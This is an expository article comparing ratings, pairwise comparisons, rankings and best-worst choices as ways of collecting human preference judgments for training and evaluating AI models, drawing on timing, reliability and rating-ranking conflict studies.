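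In the R4 study by Kharyal and colleagues, eight people gave finer ratings and then completed the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, on a scale from 1 to 7. Overall workload averaged 2.05. Mental demand and effort both averaged 2.29, and insecurity averaged only 1.29. The least favourable answer was about success, which averaged 4.86. Rating 100 clips was evidently not hard work, though the participants had no comparison task to judge it against.

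### Looking takes time, and so does deciding

White's participants took 4.3 seconds to rate a clip and 6.9 seconds to compare two, which works out to about 14 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. Because each comparison covers two clips, they got through more clips a minute by comparing (17.4) than by rating (about 14).

An obvious explanation for the slower answers is that a comparer has two things to look at. Let *r* be the time it takes to watch or read one item, *a* the time it takes to settle on a score, and *b* the time it takes to choose between two items. A rating then takes *r* + *a* and a comparison takes 2*r* + *b*, so the comparison is quicker only if

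*a* > *r* + *b*

Comparing two items is faster than rating one only if settling on a score takes longer than looking at a second item and choosing between them. Comparing should therefore become slower relative to rating as items get longer, unless longer items also make it harder to settle on a score.

Two small studies suggest that comparing is easier than rating, though not always faster. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people took 27.3 seconds on average to rate a painting but only 10.7 to compare two. People can take in a painting quickly, but deciding what score it deserves is slow. For image captions, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant difference between the time its eight participants took to rate and to compare. A rating took only about 10 seconds, much of it spent reading. The participants still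 said that comparing felt more natural and less ambiguous.

Comparing paintings also saves less time than it first appears, because each painting needs several comparisons. The art study estimated that rating 1,000 paintings five times each would take 38 hours. Five comparisons per painting would take about 15 hours, but ten, which the study describes as giving comparable performance, would take 30. These timings come from groups of only seven people, with one person losing interest in one group and two in the other.

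*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of 15 art experts, found instead that neither format was consistently quicker. The experts' median times ranged from 12 to 46 seconds per painting for ratings and from 21 to 28 seconds per pair for comparisons. While rating, they had a side panel with examples of each level of the five-point scale, which probably made scores easier to choose. In total, however, they spent about 7 hours rating and 108 hours comparing. Since the times per answer were similar, the difference must come mostly from how many pairs the researchers asked about.

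For the simulated cheetah, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating. The extra viewing can't fully explain this, because watching two clips instead of one at most doubles the viewing time. Choosing between two clips must therefore have taken more than twice as long as judging one. White and colleagues attribute this mainly to pairs of clips that looked almost the same.

None of these studies timed people on long chatbot answers. If each answer takes two minutes to read, a comparison takes at least four, and deciding ten seconds faster hardly matters. The extra reading isn't wasted if the developer wants judgments of both answers anyway, but annotators waste time when they have to reread an answer that appears in several pairs.

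### Ranking more than two options

A longer ranking avoids much of this rereading. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation*, timed 408 Mechanical Turk workers as they dragged New York hotels into order. Each hotel had a guest rating, a price, and travel times to Times Square and the nearest airport. One group of 202 workers ranked every hotel in sets of two to ten. They took about 5.33 seconds per hotel on average, or 10.7 seconds for two hotels and 53 for ten.

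The longer ranking therefore looks much faster than separate comparisons. Sorting ten hotels would typically take about 22 comparisons, even if they were well chosen, and at 10.7 seconds each that is almost four minutes. The other 206 workers saw ten hotels and ordered only their top *k*, which took about 32.25 + 1.38*k* seconds. Picking just the favourite took 34 seconds, and ordering all ten took 46. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that people first have to read about all the hotels and form an opinion of them, however many they then put in order.

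Rankings should not necessarily be as long as possible. The researchers fitted a straight line for simplicity, so their formula can't show whether each extra hotel gets harder to place. They measured time but not mistakes. Workers also earned 30 cents for tasks that took nearly six minutes on average, which gave them a reason to hurry. Shah and colleagues cite advice from Saaty and Ozdemir (2003) to compare no more than seven options at once, because people can hold only so much in mind. Each hotel was described by four features that fit on one line of a screen, so ranking nine essays would take much more reading than ranking nine hotels.

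Zintgraf and colleagues looked at what people think of longer rankings. They collected 50 responses on Mechanical Turk from people choosing between job offers, which differed in salary, days of working from home and length of probation. The participants followed a written description of someone else's preferences, and spent one minute on each of three formats:

- In pairwise comparison, the winner of each round faced a new job.
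- In ranking, participants placed each new job in an ordered list of all the jobs so far.
- In clustering, they picked the best job and sorted the rest into a good group and a bad group.

People gave about 15 pairwise answers in the minute, against 8 to 10 for ranking and clustering. But nine ranking answers put ten jobs in order, which gives 45 pairwise comparisons. Most participants found the effort acceptable in every format, though slightly more thought ranking was too much work than thought so of the other two. Comparing pairs also gave them the strongest sense that the program understood what they wanted. Even so, they most often put ranking first as a tool for making decisions. Clustering, the closest of the three to rating, came last. The researchers had expected it to be the easiest and most popular, and had no good explanation for the result. All three formats led to similarly good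 jobs.

Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam then used the same program to choose traffic-light settings for a busy area, where each setting had 11 measures of delays and queues. Both preferred ranking because it made the options easier to compare. They ended up with the same setting when ranking, but with different settings when comparing pairs. The times don't show which format was quicker. One expert took about 13 seconds per ranking answer and 11 per comparison, while the other took about 31 seconds per ranking answer and 8 per comparison, but both spent longer in total on the format they tried first.

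Zintgraf and colleagues suspect that people like the format they find slightly harder because a visible list gives them more control and lets them check a new option against earlier ones. That seems plausible, particularly for people making their own decisions. These benefits may matter less to annotators, who don't have to live with the option they choose.

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a tool for comparing whole groups of robot behaviours. In a test, nine of the ten experts gave more preferences with it than with ordinary pairs, and the error rate was 10.8%, compared with 12.8% for pairs. The gain in accuracy is small for a test of ten people, but the extra speed didn't seem to cause more mistakes.

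### What makes a question hard

Nearly equal options are a problem mainly for comparisons. Someone who sees two similar clips of a running cheetah can immediately call both "good", but has to look for a difference to say which is better. Rating is harder when an item is near the border between two classes, such as a clip that is almost good, and adding classes creates more borders.

That may be one reason why long scales can backfire. In a test by White and colleagues, one of the researchers trained the cheetah with every number of classes from two to eight, three times each. The cheetah ran better with three to seven classes than with two or eight. The researchers suggest that when there are many classes, it is hard to give each one a clear meaning and keep to it. But the test involved only one person, who knew the method well, and it didn't measure how hard the ratings were to give. At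 least one person in the R4 study chose to use 12 classes, so long scales don't put everyone off.

Options that differ on many features are hard to judge in either format. But if one job has a higher salary and is at least as good in every other way, choosing it is easy, though scoring it from 1 to 7 may not be. The Amsterdam study removed these easy cases. It started with 256 traffic settings and dropped any that another setting matched or beat on every measure, leaving 75 that each involved a trade-off. In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, workers had to judge taglines on originality, clarity and relevance together. Scoring one tagline took about 34 seconds, compared with 9 for scoring the relevance of an image. An annotator who has to weigh accuracy against politeness and length faces the same difficulty, whether picking a winner or giving a score. Putting a number on the difference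 usually takes even longer.

Long sessions make all of this worse, though the evidence is thin. White and colleagues suggest that fatigue and wandering attention might make ratings inconsistent, but they didn't measure either. Comparing took the art experts an average of about seven hours each, and rating took less than half an hour. Seven hours is a lot to ask, even if each comparison is pleasant enough. Paid annotators may keep going anyway, but patients sometimes give up on long health questionnaires.

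People may also be undecided. A strict comparison forces them to choose anyway, and someone who can't tell two options apart may spend a long time on an arbitrary choice. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) compared a three-way choice, in which participants picked one of two robot behaviours or "About Equal", with a scale on which they marked how strongly they preferred one. Participants found the three-way choice slightly but consistently easier, and there was no significant difference in how well they felt they could express themselves. The three-way choice seems a good default for close calls, as long as the developer doesn't need to know how strong the preference is.

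Other systems let people skip the question. *Promptable Behaviors* (2023) describes a method for teaching robots individual preferences that lets users skip any pair they can't distinguish. It also offers comparisons between groups of behaviours, on the grounds that groups with distinct differences are less ambiguous. Skipping is easy for the user, but it loses the evidence that the two options are close, which a tie would have kept. A tie and a skip also mean different things. Someone may think that two replies to the tenant are equally good, or may not know enough about tenancy law to judge either. It helps to offer a separate answer for each case, as Christiano and colleagues did. On a rating scale, both people might choose 4 out of 7, and the developer couldn't tell them apart from someone who thinks the reply is mediocre.

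## Which gives more reliable answers?

People can find a question easy and still answer it unreliably. "Reliable" also has four meanings that matter for training, and a format can do well on one and badly on another:

- Agreement between people is how often, or how closely, different annotators give the same answer.
- Consistency over time is how often one annotator gives the same answer again on a later occasion.
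- Accuracy is how close a single answer comes to a known truth, such as the real distance between two cities.
- The accuracy of the final estimate is how close a developer gets to the truth after combining many answers.

If annotators all mistake length for quality, they will agree with one another and probably repeat their answers next week, but they will be wrong. Averaging a hundred answers can also give an excellent result even when the individual answers are poor, as long as their errors are independent. In the online tasks by Shah and colleagues that had correct answers, comparing was more accurate than scoring. Chatbot answers can rarely be checked against a known truth, so most studies of them measure agreement or consistency instead.

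### Why the usual numbers are hard to compare

Suppose two annotators score the tenant's answers from 1 to 7. One gives A a 6 and B a 5, and the other gives A a 5 and B a 6. Their scores for each answer are one point apart, but they disagree about which answer is better. If one gives A a 7 and B a 6 and the other gives A a 3 and B a 2, their scores are four points apart, but they agree that A is better. So nobody can tell whether 70% agreement on choices is better or worse than an average distance of one point between ratings.

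The two numbers also have different chance levels. Two people who each pick one of two answers at random agree half the time. Two people who click at random on a five-point scale give the same score 20% of the time, but land within one point of each other 52% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. For ratings, researchers often use a weighted version that penalises larger gaps between ratings more. *HelpSteer2* (2024) squares the gaps, so a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1.

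Kappa can mislead too. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time. Kappa was still 0, because someone who accepted every pair without looking would have agreed with the other annotator just as often.

Filtering and processing also affect measured agreement. HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.706 after its developers removed annotators who often disagreed with others and kept the three most similar of up to five ratings. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) turned the dataset's ratings into preferences by subtracting one answer's score from the other's, and reported only 0.389. Subtraction removes whatever quality the two answers share but keeps the errors in both scores. For direct choices, the same paper reports 0.268 for the MultiPref dataset, while *HelpSteer3-Preference*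 (2025) reports 0.878 for HelpSteer2's later set of choices. These figures vary too much within each format to show which format is better.

Agreement also depends on which pairs raters compare, so a high figure may just mean that the choices were easy. In *AD4EDU* (2026), a study of spoken descriptions of university lectures for blind and partially sighted people, raters agreed on 70.4% of controlled pairs but only 52.8% of natural ones. In *TaP* (2025), agreement on pairs of AI answers was close to 80%.

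It also matters whether a figure describes one person or a group. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people's ratings of 300 AI answers had an average correlation of 0.967, and the reliability of their combined ratings was 0.996. The second number is nearly a consequence of the first. If single ratings correlate at r, the average of k ratings has a reliability of about

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

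which gives 0.996 for nine people and r = 0.967. But if r were only 0.3, the average of nine would still reach 0.79. *LLMAdBench* (2026), in which people compared ways of placing advertisements in chatbot answers, reports that results from random halves of the data correlated at about 0.97. That is good evidence that the totals are stable, but not that any one person's choices are.

### How ratings go wrong

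People use rating scales differently. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) gives the example of a lenient reviewer who always scores between 0.6 and 1 and a strict one who always scores between 0 and 0.4. If each reviews a different paper, the lenient reviewer's paper gets the higher score even if it is worse. Reviewers can also differ in how widely they spread their scores, so one reviewer's step from 0.2 to 0.3 might mean the same as another's step from 0.1 to 0.9.

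HelpSteer2's annotators also seem to differ in how they use the rating scale. The dataset doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, grouped its ratings by their place in each list. Some groups had high average scores with little spread, while others had larger gaps between the two answers in a pair. Each group may mix several people, so the real differences between annotators could be larger.

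One person's standard can also drift. *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* (Burton, Burton and colleagues, 2019) points out that raters have to remember their earlier scores to stay calibrated. After twenty awful answers, a rater might give a mediocre one a 6. Shah and colleagues mention biases that change over time but didn't measure them, so it is unclear how much drift matters in practice.

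Scores can also cluster near the top of the scale. When people in the PRISM dataset rated the importance of various qualities of AI answers from 0 to 100, helpfulness averaged 89.6, factuality 88.7 and fluency 86.8. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that 33 of the 1,396 people analysed gave all seven qualities the same score. Some of them may have had no preference, but the scale also let them avoid choosing between the qualities.

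Subtracting each annotator's average score corrects for leniency, but it also removes real differences in quality when some annotators happened to receive better answers. Wang and Shah quote the program chair of a large machine learning conference in 2012, who tried adjusting reviewers' scores and generally found it significantly harmful. They attribute this to corrections that are too simple for how people really use scales, and to having too few scores per reviewer to estimate even simple corrections.

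### How comparisons go wrong

A lenient annotator and a strict one can pick the same answer from a pair, so comparisons avoid most of these problems. But annotators may favour the answer on the left, or the one they read last. If a developer always puts the new model's answers on the left, this bias looks like an improvement. Shuffling the order, as in *LLMAdBench*, turns the bias into noise. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports some biases in its annotators' choices but calls them small compared with those of AI judges.

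People can also contradict themselves by making circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Given only those three choices, the Bradley-Terry model gives A, B and C the same score. Someone clicking at random produces a cycle in a quarter of triples, so cycles are a useful sign of carelessness. However, developers can only look for them if the same person judges all three pairs.

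Careless clicks also shrink the estimated gaps between answers. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time when people pay attention, but one click in ten is random. A then wins only 86% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry gap falls from 2.2 to 1.8. If A wins 99% of the time when people pay attention, the gap falls from 4.6 to 2.8. So carelessness shrinks the largest gaps the most, such as the one between giving useful advice and posting the landlord's address.

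Raters can be careless too. Burton and colleagues excluded two people who pressed a single key throughout one rating task. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about people, excluded 151 of 972 choices for failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or other odd behaviour. Such filtering is sensible, but it often makes published reliability higher than a developer would get from unfiltered annotators.

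### Asking the same people twice

Repeating a question is one of the few ways to test whether answers about taste are reliable. Much of the evidence from such tests is about best-worst choices, in which people pick the best and worst of a small set of options. These choices give a partial ranking, and with four options they determine the order of five of the six pairs, as *You are an expert annotator* (2024) notes. An option's score is usually the number of times people picked it as best minus the number of times they picked it as worst. Researchers who want a fixed scale divide this by the number of times the option appeared.

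Burton and colleagues had people judge faces with either best-worst choices or ratings from 1 to 9, then repeat the task a few days later. In *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026) had people judge ten life values, such as benevolence and power, twice within minutes. About 100 ranked the full list both times, and another 100 made best-worst choices. The faces results below are ordinary correlations, and the values results are Kendall's tau, which measures how similar two orders are.

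| What people judged | Time between tests | Best-worst | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness of faces | 5 to 6 days | 0.66 | 0.53 (rating) |
| Trustworthiness of faces | About 4 days | 0.76 | 0.63 (rating) |
| Importance of life values | Minutes | 0.69 | 0.47 (full ranking) |

Best-worst choices did better than ratings each time. They also did better in *Beyond Likert ratings* (Burton, Burton and colleagues, 2021), a smaller study of 73 children aged five and six.

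But in the distinctiveness study of faces, people making best-worst choices answered more questions than the raters. They saw 30 sets of five faces, so they made 60 picks and saw each face five times, while the raters gave each of the 30 faces one score. By the averaging formula, two scores per face would raise the ratings' correlation from 0.53 to about 0.69, slightly above best-worst. That estimate is optimistic, since someone who rates a face twice in one session will probably remember the first score. Still, much of the advantage of best-worst choices could come from asking more questions.

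*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) compared two ways of judging how positive or negative words and phrases are: rating each term, or picking the most and least positive terms in a group. It used the same number of annotations for each format, more than 64,000. When each format's annotations were split in half, the results from the two halves correlated at 0.98 for best-worst choices and 0.95 for ratings. The gap is small, and even with equal numbers of annotations, each best-worst annotation covered four terms while each rating covered one.

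The life values study shows that ranking doesn't guarantee reliable answers. Even when the descriptions stayed the same, people's two rankings had a tau of only about 0.55, meaning they reversed more than a fifth of the pairs within minutes. The middle of the list was the least stable. Sixth place changed for 81% of people, while first place changed for 54%. Liang and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to identify extremes, which is also what they do when making best-worst choices.

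Best-worst choices also had some advantages in this comparison. They took 8.6 minutes on average, against 4.6 for ranking, and each value appeared in six sets. The options within each set stayed in a fixed order, while the ranking list was shuffled. If people favoured options near the top, that habit would have made their best-worst answers more consistent and their rankings less consistent.

There is less evidence for AI answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged 75 pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, rising to 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and falling to 59% when they had called it "slightly better". Not all the changes were reversals, because switching to "about the same" also counted as a change. If every change had been a reversal and all pairs were equally hard,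 68% would mean that people give their usual answer about 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68).

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a similar test with ratings, in which people scored how alike two AI answers were on a five-point scale. Different people agreed only modestly, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another measure that corrects for chance) of 0.33 for meaning and 0.61 for form. But when the same person saw a pair again with the order reversed, the new score was always within one point of the old one. This is far better than chance, but it can't be compared with the 68%, because a one-point change may or may not change which answer wins.

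To test whether people give the same answer twice, researchers have to hide the first answer from them. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 returning participants what they had written earlier about how an AI should behave, and asked if it still represented their preferences. This tests whether people still agree with an old answer, which is easier than giving the same answer again without seeing it.

### What happens with many answers

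For the final estimate, Shah and colleagues' theorem gives both formats the same rate of improvement, so the noise in each answer decides which is better. The exact bounds use σ_c for the noise in a rating and σ_o for the noise in the perceived difference between two items, which follows Thurstone's simplest model. A developer spreads n answers evenly over d items, or over all pairs of them. With the best method of estimation and the least favourable true scores, the expected squared error per item is

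ratings: σ_c² d/n

comparisons: between 0.0008κ × σ_o² d/n and (5/κ²) × σ_o² d/n

Here κ = Φ(2B/σ_o) × (1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)), where Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve below x, and B is the furthest any item can be from the average.

These bounds are too loose to show how low the noise in comparisons has to be. If B equals σ_o, κ is about 0.022, and the constants for comparisons run from about 0.00002 to 10,000. Comparisons are then sure to be more reliable only if they have less than a hundredth of the noise of ratings, and ratings are sure to be more reliable only if comparisons are more than 200 times as noisy. Every realistic case falls between these two limits. The 2015 version, by Shah and colleagues, proves similar bounds for a wider class of models, but it leaves most of the constants unspecified and assumes that the noise level is known.

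For many items of similar quality, the usual large-sample calculation gives a rough answer. The constant for comparisons is π/4, or about 0.79, so they are more reliable than ratings if their noise, σ_o, is less than about 1.13 times the noise in ratings, σ_c. If people perceived each item with the same noise in both formats, a comparison would contain two such errors and σ_o would be 1.41 times σ_c. Comparisons would then need about 57% more answers than ratings. They can do better than ratings only if comparing is a less noisy mental process, as Shah and colleagues' experiments suggest it is for some tasks. Comparisons also become less useful as items get further apart in quality. A pair that differs by 2σ_o gives only about a fifth as much information about the gap as an evenly matched pair.

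The choice of pairs also matters. If a developer compares many answers within each of two large groups but only one pair across them, how the two groups rank against each other depends on that pair. Shah and colleagues' bound on the total squared error then grows with the cube of the number of answers instead of the square. They recommend comparing each answer with a few others spread across the whole set, which works about as well as comparing every pair.

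The theorem treats errors in ratings as independent, so it doesn't account for leniency. If one generous annotator scores all of a model's answers, collecting more scores from the same person won't remove the bias.

### Can badly calibrated scores still help?

Wang and Shah proved that scores can provide useful information beyond their order, even if an adversary chooses how each reviewer distorts them, as long as each reviewer still gives better papers higher scores. This contradicts the conclusion of many researchers that only the order is worth keeping when scores are badly calibrated in unknown ways.

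Their simplest case has two papers and two reviewers, who each score one paper at random. There is no order to use, because nobody has seen both papers. Suppose the lenient reviewer would give the better paper 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, and the strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. There are two possible outcomes:

| The better paper goes to | Its score | The other paper's score | Gap | Paper with the higher score |
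|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lenient reviewer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | The better one |
| The strict reviewer | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | The worse one |

Always choosing the higher-scoring paper is right half the time, the same as guessing. But the gap between the scores is larger when that choice is right, so Wang and Shah choose the higher-scoring paper with probability (1 + w)/2, where w increases with the gap. With w = gap / (1 + gap), they would choose it 72% of the time when it is the right choice and 64% of the time when it is wrong, making them right 54% of the time overall. They proved that this method always beats guessing, and that no method without randomness can do so in every case.

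The advantage can be tiny, though, and the result doesn't mean that developers should ask for ratings instead of comparisons, because it compares scores with the order contained in those same scores. If one reviewer who never made mistakes had compared both papers, a single answer would have shown which was better. Wang and Shah also say that their assumptions fit peer review better than quick online tasks, where people's scores may not match their own rankings.

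*Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) reaches a less favourable result for ratings. In their model, everyone agrees on the order of the items, but each person has a hidden threshold and gives a thumbs-up only to items above it. A person's ratings can separate two items only if that person's threshold lies between them. Getting a near-perfect order of n items from ratings therefore requires a number of people proportional to n², while the number of comparisons needed grows only as n log n.

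Suppose 100 items are being rated, with scores and thresholds spread evenly at random. After 10,000 people have rated them, about one neighbouring pair would still be unresolved on average. Resolving every pair would take an infinite number of raters on average, because some items may be almost identical. A person who never makes mistakes could sort the same items with fewer than 600 well-chosen comparisons.

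Differences in people's thresholds are useful, because if everyone had the same threshold, the ratings would only divide the items into two groups. The model's assumption that people can always order two nearly identical items correctly also favors comparisons. In practice, people repeated only 59% of their slight preferences between AI answers after three days. Developers also may not need to know which of two nearly identical answers is better. The result is a good reason not to expect a fine ranking from thumbs-up buttons, but scales with more steps should lose less information.

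### Whose answers to trust

Combining answers works less well when a developer wants to know what one person likes. Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied 29,347 ratings of AI answers in PRISM. For each participant, they estimated how much features such as length and formatting affected the ratings. They then split each person's conversations randomly into halves and made the same estimates for each half. Across people, the estimates from the two halves had an average correlation of 0.021, which is close to zero.

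A statistical model of the whole group still found lasting differences between people, especially in how much they liked longer answers. Simulations with differences of that size produced similarly low correlations, because the median participant had only six conversations. By the averaging formula, an estimate of one person's tastes would need more than 100 conversations to reach a reliability of 0.5. Adding personal information improved predictions of which answer someone would rate higher by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's combined ratings improved them by 1.11 points. PRISM collected ratings, so these results don't show whether the same number of comparisons would have done better.

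For general training, developers can instead give more weight to the annotators who seem most reliable. Huang and colleagues' method assumes that each pair has a hidden true answer, which is A, B or a tie. It starts by guessing the true answers, then uses those guesses to estimate how often each annotator gives each label for each true answer. It uses the estimates to improve the guesses and repeats the process until the guesses settle. It then drops the ties and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. In the version used for the main results, if the annotators are equally reliable, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 split gets 0.51, so the split pair still counts more than half as much as the unanimous one.

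The method labelled 29% of pairs as ties in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2, compared with 12% in both under simple pooling. Models trained this way did better in most tests. With DPO and MultiPref, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, though a Qwen model's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

Reliability scores need careful interpretation. Annotators in MultiPref averaged 0.65, compared with 0.33 for random answers, but the lowest scores mostly belonged to people who had judged very few pairs. An annotator can also get a low score by disagreeing with the majority, whether from carelessness or from unusual but steady tastes. According to *Diverging Preferences*, annotators preferred different answers in 24% of HelpSteer2 examples, not counting cases where everyone's preference was slight or absent. Asking annotators to judge some pairs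 twice would help tell careless annotators from those with unusual tastes, because the careless ones should change their answers more often.

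## Why do people's rankings and ratings of the same things disagree?

Someone can rank A above B and still give B the higher score. This can be a slip, or the rating scale may be too coarse to separate two close answers. Ranking and rating can also draw attention to different things, in which case more careful annotators wouldn't remove the conflict. The best-known test on AI answers doesn't separate these causes, and most of the conflicts it found involve ties.

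### Conflicts in six pairs out of ten

In 2023, Bansal and colleagues took 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Thirteen people on Mechanical Turk scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared them in pairs. Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined the judgments of three of them. They then checked whether the answer with the higher score also won the comparison.

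| | Rankers chose answer 1 | Rankers chose answer 2 | Rankers called a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters scored answer 1 higher | 13.1% | 7.8% | 8.2% |
| Raters scored answer 2 higher | 6.4% | 14.2% | 9.3% |
| Raters scored them equally | 12.4% | 15.1% | 13.3% |

Ratings and rankings agreed on 40.6% of pairs and conflicted on the rest, hence the paper's headline figure of 60%. But in 45% of all pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The two formats produced opposite winners in only 14% of all pairs. That is still a third of the pairs where both had a winner, compared with the half expected by chance.

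Rounding may have created some of the ties. For a related analysis, the researchers averaged three people's scores and rounded the result to a whole number. If they did the same here, averages of 4.67 and 5.33 would have tied at 5.

Nobody gave both ratings and rankings, so the 60% doesn't measure how often people contradict themselves. Some of it is ordinary disagreement between people, which Bansal and colleagues roughly measured among their rankers. They compared one person's choice with the majority of three others, giving one point for a match and half a point if only one side called a tie. The average was 62.7%. Scored the same way, the ratings and rankings in the table agree 63.1% (40.6 + 45.0/2), so the ratings matched the rankings about as well as one ranker matched the others. Unrelated answers with the same shares of wins and ties would score about 56%.

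The format could still have had an effect. Each side of the table combines three people's judgments, and two groups of three should agree better than one person and a group of three. But the effect is probably much smaller than one might infer from the 60% figure, because people who all make comparisons also disagree mostly about ties. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared the same 120 pairs of answers, and 63% of their disagreements were between someone who chose a tie and someone who picked a winner, compared with 76% in Bansal's table.

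GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, rated and compared the answers in 42,000 pairs, and its ratings conflicted with its comparisons in 58% of them. The way the researchers collected these judgments might explain the conflicts, but differences between people can't, because one model made all the judgments. The researchers asked for each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, and recorded a tie if the model's choice changed. This contributed to a tie rate of 47%. Ratings tied in 57% of pairs because the model's scores clustered at 5 and 6. The instructions also differed, because the model had to think step by step before scoring but had to give only its choice when comparing. The two formats named opposite winners in 9% of all pairs, or 38% of those where both had a winner. In a smaller test, GPT-4's ratings and comparisons conflicted in 50% of pairs.

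Human raters and rankers tended to disagree when the two answers' scores were closer. The scores were 1.28 points apart on average when the raters and rankers picked opposite winners, compared with 1.58 when they picked the same one.

Some people also explained their judgments, and one case suggests that the raters and rankers were looking for different things. The prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, using the word "peeling" and following a long list of rules. One answer followed some of the rules. The other broke nearly all of them but told a story about sharing an orange. Raters gave the first answer 4, 4 and 5, and the second 2, 1 and 2. Yet two of the three rankers chose the second, and one of them called the first "kind of boring in comparison". The raters seem to have checked each answer against the instructions, while at least one ranker chose the answer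 that was more fun. The paper's abstract describes a different pattern, in which raters reward dense answers and rankers prefer accurate ones, so it is hard to say how raters and rankers usually differ.

### Tests that favour their own format

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its rankings. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca wrote 64 answers and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People judged the selected answers against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, either by comparing the two or by scoring each one alone.

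When people compared, Alpaca's ordinary answers won 33.9% of the time. Picking answers with the rating-trained model raised this by 5.3 points, and picking with the ranking-trained model raised it by 11.2. When people gave scores instead, the gains were 5 points for the rating-trained model and 4.3 for the ranking-trained one. A developer who tested only with comparisons would conclude that ranking data was about twice as good, and one who tested only with ratings would see no real difference. (Each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the gap between 5 and 4.3 means nothing.)

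In a further test with a different type of reward model and GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, each model did better when judged in the format it was trained on. The rating-trained model led by 47.7% to 42.0% on ratings, and the ranking-trained model led by 47.3% to 43.9% on comparisons. The loss wasn't the cause, because the pattern remained when the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons and trained both models with the same loss. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo had also supplied the training data. If it tended to score confident answers too highly, for example, the rating-trained model would have learned to give confident answers and gained an advantage on the rating test.

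### Later tests on stronger models

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) repeated the check with AI judges, and also counted a pair as a conflict if it was tied in one format but not the other. Scores from 1 to 5 conflicted with comparisons in 28% of pairs for GPT-4o, 23% for Llama-3.1-70B and 37% for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B. These figures are far below 58%, but better judging can't be the whole reason. The test set contained equal numbers of answers at every score level, so many of its pairs were probably easy.

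More capable reasoning doesn't necessarily reduce conflicts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 had conflicts in 59% of pairs, twice the rate of the ordinary Llama of the same size. All of these judges are much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

Wang and colleagues blame much of the conflict on the coarse scale, and the results of their remedy support this. A model that assigns a 60% probability to a 4 and 40% to a 5 normally outputs a 4. The researchers use the average, 4.4, instead, and ask for scores out of 100 to give the scale more steps. Conflicts fell to 23% for GPT-4o and 15% for Llama-3.1-70B, with no change to either model.

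AI judges' scores crowd together near the top, as people's do. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), two of the judges gave even rejected answers average scores between 7 and 8. In *Before the Action* (2026), which tests how well AI models come up with hypotheses, at least 95% of scores in scientific fields were 4 or higher out of 5. Rankings of the models from head-to-head contests and from scores had a Kendall's tau between 0.52 and 0.82, depending on the field, which means the two methods put 9% to 24% of model pairs in opposite orders.

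Comparisons sometimes detect differences that scores miss, but a forced choice can also make a difference look real when it isn't. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 closely matched pairs 50 times in each format. The average scores were only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a ten-point scale, yet the models still picked winners. On average, 13.6% of their choices went against their own majority, and on one question the figure was 56%.

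There is less new evidence about people. *PRISM-X* collected the right kind of data, because 530 people both ranked and rated the same four chatbots after talking to them. But the participants gave both answers in one sitting, so they could easily have made their scores fit their rankings. A better test would separate the two formats by a few days and repeat each one.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

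Psychologists knew long before chatbots that two ways of asking can produce opposite preferences. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed students pairs of bets like this one:

| | Chance of winning | Otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | Lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | Lose $2 | $3.94 |

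In the first experiment, 173 students looked at pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot, and chose which they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Students often chose the safe bet but set a higher price on the long shot, and 127 of them did this every time they had chosen a safe bet. Many of those 127 presumably saw nothing odd in this, because they priced the bets one at a time.

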